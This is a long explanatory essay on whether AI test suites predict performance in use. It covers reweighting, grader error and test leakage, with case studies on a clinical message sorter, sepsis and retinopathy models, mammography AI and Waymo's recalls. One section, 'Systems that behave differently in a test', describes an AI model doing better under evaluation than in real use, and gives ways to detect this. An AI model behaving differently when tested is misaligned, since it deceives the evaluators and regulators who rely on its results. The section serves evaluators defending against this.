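The first step is to define the conditions of use. For automated driving, engineers call these the operational design domain. The international standards body ISO (2022) defines it as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including places, times and surroundings. For the message sorter, the conditions might be messages written in English by adult patients and sent at hours when staff can act on the answers.

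The builder then lists the factors that vary within those conditions and may affect the answer. Messages vary in length, spelling, where the urgent symptom appears and whether the sender is the patient. The builder divides each factor into a few values, such as short, medium and long for length, and estimates how often each value occurs.

Counting real messages is the best way to estimate these frequencies, but rare values need large samples. If five messages in a random sample of 1,000 are rare and hazardous, the best estimate of their share is 0.5%, but the true share could be from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

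The builder also has to know which factors go together. Suppose 5% of messages are long and 4% are written for someone else. If the two factors were unrelated, 0.2% of messages would be both. But if a quarter of the messages written for someone else are long, the share is 1%. A suite that matched each factor's rate but treated the two as unrelated would contain only a fifth as many of these messages as it should.

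### What each source of cases can represent

| Source of cases | What it represents well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Archived records | Real wording and real frequencies | Rare emergencies, new sites, patients who phoned instead |
| Experts | Hazards that doctors know about, however rare | Frequencies, and hazards nobody thought of |
| Simulation | Many versions of a situation, including dangerous ones | Whatever the simulator's makers omitted or got wrong |
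| Combinations of factors | Unusual pairings that no record contains | Frequencies |
| Deliberate search for failures | Weaknesses of this particular system | Any usable failure rate |

Records are the only source in the table that includes frequencies, and these may be out of date. For example, if a clinic advertises that it sorts messages instantly, patients who used to phone about urgent problems may start to write. Experts can write messages to fill the gaps, but they describe problems as experts would. A physician who invents a message about a heart attack may mention chest pain, whereas a real patient may complain of bad heartburn since lunch.

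A simulator can omit the step at which a system is most likely to fail. ISO notes that only a simulation can contain a complete description of a traffic scene, because sensors on a real road give an incomplete and uncertain picture. A simulator that gives the driving software the exact position of every pedestrian therefore tests the software's decisions but not its ability to detect pedestrians.

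Combinatorial testing covers many conditions with few cases. Suppose messages vary on four factors, each with three possible values. There are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen messages can include every pairing of values from any two factors. Each value appears in three of the nine, whether it occurs in half of all real messages or in one of a thousand. Wiesbrock (2026) therefore argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that the results are not valid for an AI system without further information about its target environment. This is true of the pass rate, but a combination that makes the sorter fail is worth knowing about even if nobody knows how common it is.

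The same goes for a deliberate search, in which testers keep changing a message until the sorter gets it wrong. If they succeed in 30 of 1,000 attempts, the 3% rate depends on their skill and persistence, and could be much higher or lower than the failure rate on messages patients send.

### Adding frequencies to a description of use

Wiesbrock, who works for a Berlin software company, illustrates the problem with a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The same program has an accuracy of 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%.

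To avoid such disputes, he proposes a probabilistic model of the conditions of use. The modeller starts with a structured list, called an ontology, of everything that can occur and the properties each thing can have. For an automatic train, his example, the list covers the type of line, the length and curvature of each piece of track, the signals, the weather, and vehicles on nearby roads. The modeller then divides each property into ranges, and each combination of ranges forms a class of situations.

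Each class needs a probability, but ten properties with three values each make 59,049 classes, too many to enter by hand. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller enters only how often each value occurs overall and a rule for each link between properties, such as that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each class. To produce a test suite, a computer draws classes at random according to those probabilities and fills in exact values, such as a curve radius within the chosen range.

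Wiesbrock's *uniformity hypothesis* is that the modeller should keep dividing the situations into classes until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. He admits that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources, but maintains that any approximation of the real frequencies is better than none. He cites his earlier experiments on a simple example, in which even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial ones.

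### One sorter at two clinics

An evaluator who knows how often each group occurs in actual use can also reweight the results of an existing suite, as in importance sampling, so that each group counts in proportion to its share of that use. The next table shows the reweighted results for the invented dossier at two places with different patients.

| Group of messages | Failure rate in the test | Share at a day clinic | Contribution | Share at an out-of-hours service | Contribution |
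|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common variations | 0.5% | 95% | 0.475% | 70% | 0.35% |
| Unusual but expected | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.068% | 20% | 0.30% |
| Rare and hazardous | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.03% | 10% | 0.60% |
| Expected failure rate | | | 0.57% | | 1.25% |

Neither result matches the 2% in the dossier, which would be right only for a clinic with the same mix of messages as the suite. There is probably no such clinic. If the company had written 800 hazardous messages and 400 common ones, the same sorter's expected failure rate would have been 3.1%.

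The overall failure rate at the out-of-hours service is about twice that at the day clinic, but if each receives 10,000 messages a month, the sorter will fail on about 60 hazardous messages at the out-of-hours service and about three at the day clinic. A regulator could use the same test results to approve the sorter for the day clinic and refuse it for the out-of-hours service. The company should therefore report the three rates separately, so that each buyer can weight them by its own mix of messages.

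Most of the day clinic's 0.57% comes from the four failures among common messages. Allowing for chance in that count alone, the clinic's true failure rate could be from about 0.2% to 1.3%. Testing about 1,820 common messages, 150 unusual ones and 30 hazardous ones would have given the most precise estimate of the overall rate, with a margin of error about 30% narrower. But 30 hazardous messages would have shown very little about the errors most likely to kill someone, so the company could reasonably accept a less precise overall estimate.

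Reweighting also assumes that the test messages in each group resemble those that arrive in use. Suppose 80 of the 800 common messages in the test were longer than 400 words and all four failures were among them, a failure rate of 5%. If 20% of the day clinic's common messages are that long, the sorter will fail on 1% of its common messages, and the expected overall rate rises from 0.57% to about 1.05%. Wiesbrock's uniformity hypothesis addresses this problem. The evaluator could solve it here by making long common messages a separate group, but only after somebody suspects that length matters.

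Wiesbrock's claim that any approximation of the frequencies is better than none seems too strong. If the out-of-hours service used the day clinic's shares, it would expect a failure rate of 0.57% but get 1.25%. It would also expect three failures a month on hazardous messages when it should prepare for 60. The uncorrected estimate of 2% would have been too high, which is the safer error.

### Known and unknown hazards

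Reweighting cannot correct for a situation that is missing from the test suite. A car industry standard on this problem, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. ISO calls the circumstances that set off such a mistake a *triggering condition*.

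The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Hardware AI Review's *What Is SOTIF?* explains that a known situation is one the engineers have identified. The situations the message sorter faces can be divided the same way.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A repeat-prescription request full of spelling mistakes | An urgent symptom late in a long message |
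| Unknown | A harmless local expression that nobody put in the suite | A local expression for chest pain that nobody put in the suite |

ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* describes the standard's aim as proving that the vehicle behaves safely in known situations and that unknown, unsafe situations are sufficiently unlikely. These two aims need different test cases. For known hazards, engineers can improve the system, restrict where people may use it or hand control to a person, and then retest the same situations. Edge cases written by experts are well suited to testing known hazards.

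Experts cannot write cases about hazards that nobody has identified, so testing for unknown hazards requires cases that nobody selected. One of ISO's example targets is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Engineers can then work on any new hazard that appears during the run. For the sorter, the equivalent would be a large random sample of real messages. The invented dossier has 400 hazardous messages that experts thought of and no random sample, so it contains much better evidence about known hazards than about unknown ones.

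ISO also includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while an assistance system steers. Similarly, a patient might report chest pain in a form meant for repeat prescriptions. If the company tested only messages sent through the right form, it would have no evidence of how the system handles this kind of misuse.

### Estimating how often new failure modes will appear

A random sample can also give an estimate of how often failures of unknown kinds will occur. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing rule uses the number of failure modes that appeared exactly once:

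chance that the next case shows a new failure mode ≈ modes seen once ÷ number of cases.

In the invented dossier, four of the 40 failures are each unlike any other. If the 2,000 messages were a random sample from actual use, the estimated rate of failures of kinds not on the company's list would be 4 ÷ 2,000, or 0.2%. A clinic with 10,000 messages a month could then expect about 20 such failures a month.

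To see why the rule works, suppose that failure mode *i* appears in each case with probability pᵢ. The chance that it is absent from the first n cases and appears in the next one is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all modes gives

chance of a new mode in the next case = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The number of modes that an evaluator should expect to see exactly once in n + 1 cases is

expected modes seen once = (n + 1) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

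The sums are the same, so dividing the second quantity by the number of cases gives the first. An evaluator with only n cases uses the count from those n cases instead, which makes almost no difference when n is 2,000. More simply, exactly four of the 2,000 messages in the suite have a failure mode that would be new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999.

The rule's most important assumption is that the cases are independent random draws from use, and the invented dossier violates it. The evaluator can partly correct for this by using the groups. If all four unique failures were among the 800 common messages, the estimated chance of a new mode at the day clinic would be 95% × 4/800, or about one in 210. If all four were among the 400 hazardous messages, it would be 0.5% × 4/400, or one in 20,000. The dossier does not give the groups of these four failures, so a regulator should ask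 for them.

The estimate also depends on how the analysts sort the failures. If they had grouped the four unique failures under "misunderstood the patient", no failure mode would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. If they had treated every failure as unique, the estimate would be 2%, the whole failure rate. The company should set its rules for grouping failures before the test, and ideally have a second analyst sort the failures independently.

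Even with perfect sampling and sorting, four is a small count, so the chance of a new mode could plausibly be as high as 0.5%. The rule doesn't estimate how many unknown modes there are or how much harm they do, so the 20 new failures a month could be trivial, or one of them could be fatal. The rule also assumes that use stays the same, but a new kind of patient may bring failure modes that could not have appeared in the sample.

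### Errors in the reference standard and the grader

A suite with exactly the right mix of messages can still give the wrong failure rate if the scoring is unreliable. Let f be the true failure rate, a the share of correct answers that the grader wrongly fails, and b the share of wrong answers that the grader wrongly passes. Then

recorded failure rate = f × (1 − b) + (1 − f) × a,

and solving for f gives

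true failure rate = (recorded failure rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − b).

The next table shows which true rates would produce the 2% in the dossier.

| Correct answers wrongly failed | Wrong answers wrongly passed | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 0% | 30% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 10% | 0% |

Because most answers are correct, wrongly failing even a small share of them adds many failures to the count. A grader that wrongly fails 2% of correct answers could produce all 40 recorded failures by itself. The grader therefore has to be more reliable when the system is more accurate.

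A developer has much more reason to recheck the recorded failures than the passes, so the regulator should ask for both to be rechecked. If new physicians examined 300 of the 1,960 passes at random and found no mistakes, up to 1% of the passes could still be failures. That would be about 20 messages, which would raise the number of failures from 40 to 60 and the failure rate from 2% to 3%.

Automated graders let a company score far more cases than physicians could, but they can make the same mistakes as the system they score. If the company built both the sorter and the grader on the same language model, both may miss an unusual description of a stroke, and the grader would then pass the sorter's wrong answer. Comparing the grader with physicians on ordinary messages would not reveal this, so physicians should also regrade a sample of the hazardous ones.

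### Leaked cases and repeated attempts

Test cases can leak into the training data. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 messages were in that data and the sorter had learned their correct answers. All 40 failures would then be among the other 1,400 messages, and the failure rate on unfamiliar messages would be 2.9%. The company might not know about the leak. If it built the sorter on another firm's language model, it may have no list of that model's training texts. Near-copies cause the same problem, as when one message from a patient is in the training data and a follow-up from the same patient is in the test.

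The best protection against test cases leaking into the training data is to test on messages patients wrote after training ended. If the sorter does much worse on these than on older messages, either older cases leaked or patients have started writing about different things. An evaluator can separate the two explanations by comparing the sorter's performance on old and new messages about the same complaints.

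A company can also pass by luck without having seen any of the test messages. Suppose it needs a 98% pass rate on 2,000 unseen messages, and its sorter's true failure rate is 2.5%. It has about an 8% chance of passing. If the company makes ten equally poor versions and tests each on its own fresh suite, the chance that at least one passes is about 58%. Reporting only that version would make the result worthless as evidence. The regulator therefore needs to know how many versions the company tested, and the chosen version should pass another test on new cases.

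### Systems that behave differently in a test

In the best-known case of test recognition, Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the exhaust controls fully on only during them. The cars passed, but on the road they emitted far more pollution than the law allowed.

An AI model can do something similar even if its developer does not intend to deceive anyone. Test messages may be tidier than real ones, lack names and describe emergencies unusually often. A model that has learned to be more careful with such text will do better in the test than at the clinic.

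An evaluator can look for differences by training a second program to tell test messages from real ones. If it is right only half the time on an equal mix, it has found no difference between them. If it is right 90% of the time, the two sets differ, though perhaps only because somebody removed the patients' names from one of them. A more direct check is to add test messages unannounced to the clinic's ordinary stream, with staff ready to intercept them. If the sorter fails on 6% of hazardous messages in the formal test but on 12% of similar ones in the stream, the formal result does not reliably indicate how it behaves in the clinic.

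### The UN rules for automated driving

Makers of driverless vehicles cannot list every traffic situation or stage the deadly ones on public roads, so regulators combine several kinds of evidence. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules are based on a safety case and do not prescribe a single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing on the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

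GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the duties. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads, document a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after they enter use. The kinds of evidence make up for one another's weaknesses:

- *Audits* examine how the manufacturer chooses situations, records failures and controls new versions. They do not measure how well the vehicle drives.
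- *Simulation* can cover millions of variations, including collisions, but only as realistically as the simulator allows.
- *Track tests* use the real vehicle and its sensors in staged emergencies, though only a limited number of them.
- *Road tests* provide real traffic in its natural proportions, with very few emergencies.

Engineers can use track tests to check a simulator. If a vehicle stops in 30 metres in the simulator but needs 34 metres on the track, the simulator underestimates stopping distance, and some of its near misses would be collisions on a real road. The EU's earlier rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, include criteria for judging results from such virtual tools.

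The authority may run its own confirmatory tests. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would allow simulated tests within the simulator's capability. The assessor could also choose situations at the edge of the approved conditions or outside them, where the vehicle should detect that it has reached its limits. Because the manufacturer has not seen these tests, it cannot tune the vehicle to them.

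Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. There is good reason for this, since developers would soon train their systems for a fixed list of tests. The drawback is that two authorities could read the same file and disagree. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which is meant to help authorities judge evidence consistently, was still a draft when the forum voted.

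The rules exist in two legal forms. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which the parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and the EU, established on 24 June 2026 with three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The other is draft UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Those members have six months to object, under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027, so no authority could have approved a vehicle under it as of December 2026.

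### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance

A recent decision on a less automated system shows what such evidence looks like and how much of it the public can examine. On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving Supervised for use in the Netherlands. Despite the system's name, the driver remains responsible and must watch the road. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers such systems and has been in force since September 2024.

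RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority itself and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system and compared them with data from recent Teslas without it. Its experts checked how Tesla collected the data and reviewed the company's statistical analysis. The Next Web (2026) had earlier reported that Tesla contributed 1.6 million kilometres and 4,500 track tests.

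That distance is too short to measure deaths. At the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about a 1% chance of causing a death in 1.8 million kilometres. RDW must have relied on more frequent events or on its track tests, but its explanation does not include the results. RDW says it cannot always release the details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

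The comparison with other Teslas is a good idea, but its value depends on whether both groups drove on similar roads. Suppose safety problems occur twice per 100,000 km on motorways and ten times in towns, whether or not the system is used. If the cars with the system did 80% of their driving on motorways and the others did 50%, their rates would be 3.6 and 6 problems per 100,000 km. The system would appear to prevent 40% of problems even though it had no effect. RDW's experts may have corrected for this, but its explanation does not give the distance driven on each type of road.

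A few days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, asked in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other EU countries, and how it had assessed drivers who come to rely on it too much over weeks or months. The last question is particularly important because RDW attributes the system's safety partly to strict monitoring of the driver. The tests therefore need to reflect how the car and driver work together in actual use, and people who know they are being tested may stay more alert than owners on their daily commute. RDW's later explanation mentions neither night driving nor long-term reliance.

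Data from the United States, where many more drivers use Tesla's software, can't simply fill the gap. RDW said that the American and European versions are not comparable, according to CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*. If so, Tesla can't cite a good American record as proof that the European version is safe. Critics can't simply apply the findings of American investigations to the European version either, although a camera weakness, such as poor vision in glare, could affect both.

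The European version has also changed since RDW approved it. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported on 3 November that RDW had approved changes Tesla requested, including a lower limit on how far the system may exceed the speed limit. The change probably makes the car safer, but the 1.8 million kilometres were driven before it. Other EU countries may soon vote on whether to accept the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date. These countries' governments would need to know which test results still apply to the current version, and whether Dutch roads are enough like their own.

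## Whether test figures have predicted performance in use

A pass rate is a forecast of performance in use, even when the developer has carefully matched the test suite to expected use. For some systems, researchers have since measured performance in use, so the two figures can be compared. The later figure may differ because the system does worse on real cases, or because the researchers who measured it defined success differently.

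### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The FDA had not cleared the model, so hospitals had to rely on Epic's figures or run their own checks.

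*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known check. It tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the main results. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. At the hospital's alert threshold, only 12% of alerts were right and sensitivity was 33%, so the model gave no timely warning in about 1,700 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis.

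Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, whereas the Michigan researchers used clinical signs of when sepsis began. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards may look accurate in old records without giving the doctor any early warning.

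The model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse at hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies, so at least one outside study reached Epic's best figure.

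Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on the same patients in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems.

| Measurement | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC at Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | Not yet released |
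| AUC at four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were right, at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time the model performed about as well as Epic, its developer, had reported, or better. Michigan's result was 0.01 below Epic's range, and two of the other health systems had results well above it. Epic had addressed the earlier criticisms of its methods, and each health system had tuned the model on data from its own past patients before using it.

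Even an accurate AUC did not show hospitals where to set the alert threshold or how many alerts would be false. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37, so neither could have used the other's threshold. At every health system, at least 74% of alerts were false. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed cases lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

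Version 1 stayed in use after its failure was published. According to Epic, 95 organisations were using version 2 in August 2025 and more than 100 still had version 1.

### Google's retinopathy software in Thai clinics

In 2016 Google researchers published an algorithm that detected diabetic retinopathy on two sets of retinal photographs with a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93%, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. From late 2018, nurses in 11 Thai clinics used a later version. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed the work and reported in 2020 that the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room dark enough for good pictures, and slow internet connections kept patients waiting. The nurses had to refer patients with rejected photographs to a specialist, so someone with healthy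 eyes could have to travel a long way.

These problems would not have lowered the accuracy figure, because none of them is a wrong answer. A test set containing only usable photographs cannot be used to estimate how many unusable ones a clinic will take.

In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on 7,651 patients whom nine Thai primary care sites had screened with the software. The software detected sight-threatening disease with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%. Retina specialists who checked the photographs had a sensitivity of 85% and about the same specificity. The 2016 test also counted milder disease, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the algorithm seems to have read usable photographs about as well as its developers had claimed.

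### Later studies of retinopathy screening

Research on other products has found similar results. *From validation to public health impact* cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies that found an average sensitivity of 94% and an average specificity of 89%. Camera type and a country's income level explained some of the differences between studies. These averages cover only photographs good enough to grade.

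That restriction can matter more than the accuracy itself. Suppose that 21% of patients with retinopathy have unusable photographs and that the software detects 94% of the rest. The software then detects 74% of all patients with retinopathy. If the clinic refers everyone with an unusable photograph and they all attend, the programme detects 95%. If only half of them attend, it detects 85%.

IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87% in its pivotal trial, but its measured sensitivity in use depended on the reference standard. In a Dutch diabetes programme, three specialists graded patients' photographs on two scales with different thresholds for referral. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the software's sensitivity was 91% by one scale and 68% by the other, so the same results could be described as better than the trial's or much worse. By the scale that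 gave 68%, 97% of the software's negative results were still right, because few of the patients had the disease. A clinic that looked only at the 97% figure would not notice that the software had missed about a third of the cases.

A Spanish study of more than 42,000 patients compared general practitioners' work before and after the introduction of NaIA-RD, a tool that checks photographs for quality and disease. After its introduction, the doctors missed fewer cases and their specificity stayed high. But other things may have changed between the two periods, a problem that a randomised trial would have avoided.

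### The MASAI mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can work as well in use as its supporters hoped comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to that procedure or to one in which software called Transpara sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists look for cancer. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the design.

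In the early results, radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, without more false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. But finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

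Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Those rates amount to about 82 and 93 cancers, so few that the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial achieved its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a set margin.

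Screening without AI had a sensitivity of 73.8%, according to epocrates. Sensitivity with AI was about 80%, calculated from the detection and interval cancer figures. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not come with more false alarms.

MASAI measured the combined work of software and radiologists, so it would not support replacing both readers with software. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) notes that the trial tested one version of the software, Transpara 1.7.0. By the time researchers had followed the women for two years and analysed the results, more than three years had passed since the last woman joined. A company that updates its software every few months will always be selling a version that no such trial has covered.

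### What recalls can and cannot measure

Few products get a trial like MASAI, so people often look to recalls to see how AI devices have performed. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared devices with the agency's recall records up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Of these recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, which the researchers estimated was roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

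The 43% is the share of recalls that happened within a year of clearance, not the share of devices recalled in that time, which was 3.4%. The 43% is probably inflated because many of the devices were new. A device cleared in 2024 could only have had an early recall by the time the study ended.

The figure of 182 is also larger than the number of separate problems. The researchers counted each combination of recall number and device, so one fault in software shared by several products could be counted several times.

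Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of uses, and recall records contain neither. Suppose one product gives 100 wrong answers in a million uses, and its maker notices a pattern and issues a recall. Another gives 100 wrong answers in 5,000 uses, and nobody checks. The first has one recall and the second has none, although the second fails 200 times as often. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. These companies may have rushed products to market, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but they may also have sold more units or monitored them more closely.

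A recall of an AI device also does not necessarily mean that the AI failed. Many such devices are machines with an AI component, and 27 of the 182 recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards. The largest group, 109 recalls for diagnostic or measurement errors, could include badly calibrated sensors as well as bad models. Adverse-event reports have the same limits and are less certain, since a hospital can file one when it only suspects that the device caused the harm. Many harmful errors are never reported.

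Recalls can still suggest which evidence to ask for. In the study by Lee and colleagues, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Windecker and colleagues found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, and only 13 of those 43 had a reported clinical study. Recalls affected 2.6% of the devices with a reported study and 7.5% of those without.

Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker result with what appear to be the same 903 devices. After accounting for other features of the devices, they estimated that missing information about clinical studies raised the hazard of recall by 39%. The plausible range runs from 16% lower to 252% higher, so their conclusion that the two are associated is too firm. They also found signs that devices people had used incorrectly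 were more likely to be recalled, which a test of the software alone would not predict.

### Waymo's crash rate and its recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published more about its safety in use than most makers of AI products. When it announced a recall in December 2025, it claimed to have one-twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians as human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). A peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles had found much the same that year, with 92% fewer such crashes. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and any such comparison depends on finding human drivers who face similar roads, but the difference is large enough that modest errors in the comparison would not remove it.

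The company has also had to correct several kinds of failure. In May 2025 it recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It had updated the vehicles before the recall.

The fault behind the December recall was more worrying. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars would slow or stop and then drive on while the signals were still active. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a Waymo filing published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, gives the company's explanation. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car waiting for a school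 bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off.

The behaviour was new, so millions of miles of good driving by earlier versions could not have revealed it. Waymo engineers found the cause in October and wrote a fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company validated the fix, installed it on every affected vehicle by 17 November, and said that its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations.

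By late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the update (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. That count starts before the August release, so the release may not account for all of them.

At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A test of the driving software without the remote staff would count the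 car's stop as a pass.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the correction. The correction may still have had an effect, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before it and the cars drove for almost a year after it. If there had been 15 violations in the first two months and 20 in the following ten, most would have come after the correction, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 7.5 to 2. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, a claim that Bot Mutiny could not verify (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

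A similar sequence of events involved closed motorway lanes. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles because they might drive into construction zones (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). It resumed motorway service that summer. In November, after more such incidents, California barred its cars from the state's motorways, and Waymo suspended motorway driving nationwide. It then filed two further recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy, and the other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand.

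### How both records can be true

These recalls are consistent with a low crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed lanes, so those failures did not add to its crash figures.

Even a crash that injures a child might barely change Waymo's overall crash figures. Suppose that, over some distance, human drivers would have 100 injury crashes with pedestrians and Waymo's cars have about eight. Suppose also that the cars pass 100 stopped school buses over the same distance and hit a child while passing one of them. The total rises to nine, and Waymo can still report about 91% fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

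The failure can also be rare as a share of encounters. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. At 3,000 a week, the cars would have met about 27,000 in the nine weeks before the correction was complete. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in that time, which would be a pass rate of 99.96%. The true rate was probably lower, since a citation usually requires a camera on the bus. If only one encounter in 20 was on a route with cameras, the cars failed in nearly 1% of the encounters that a camera could have recorded.

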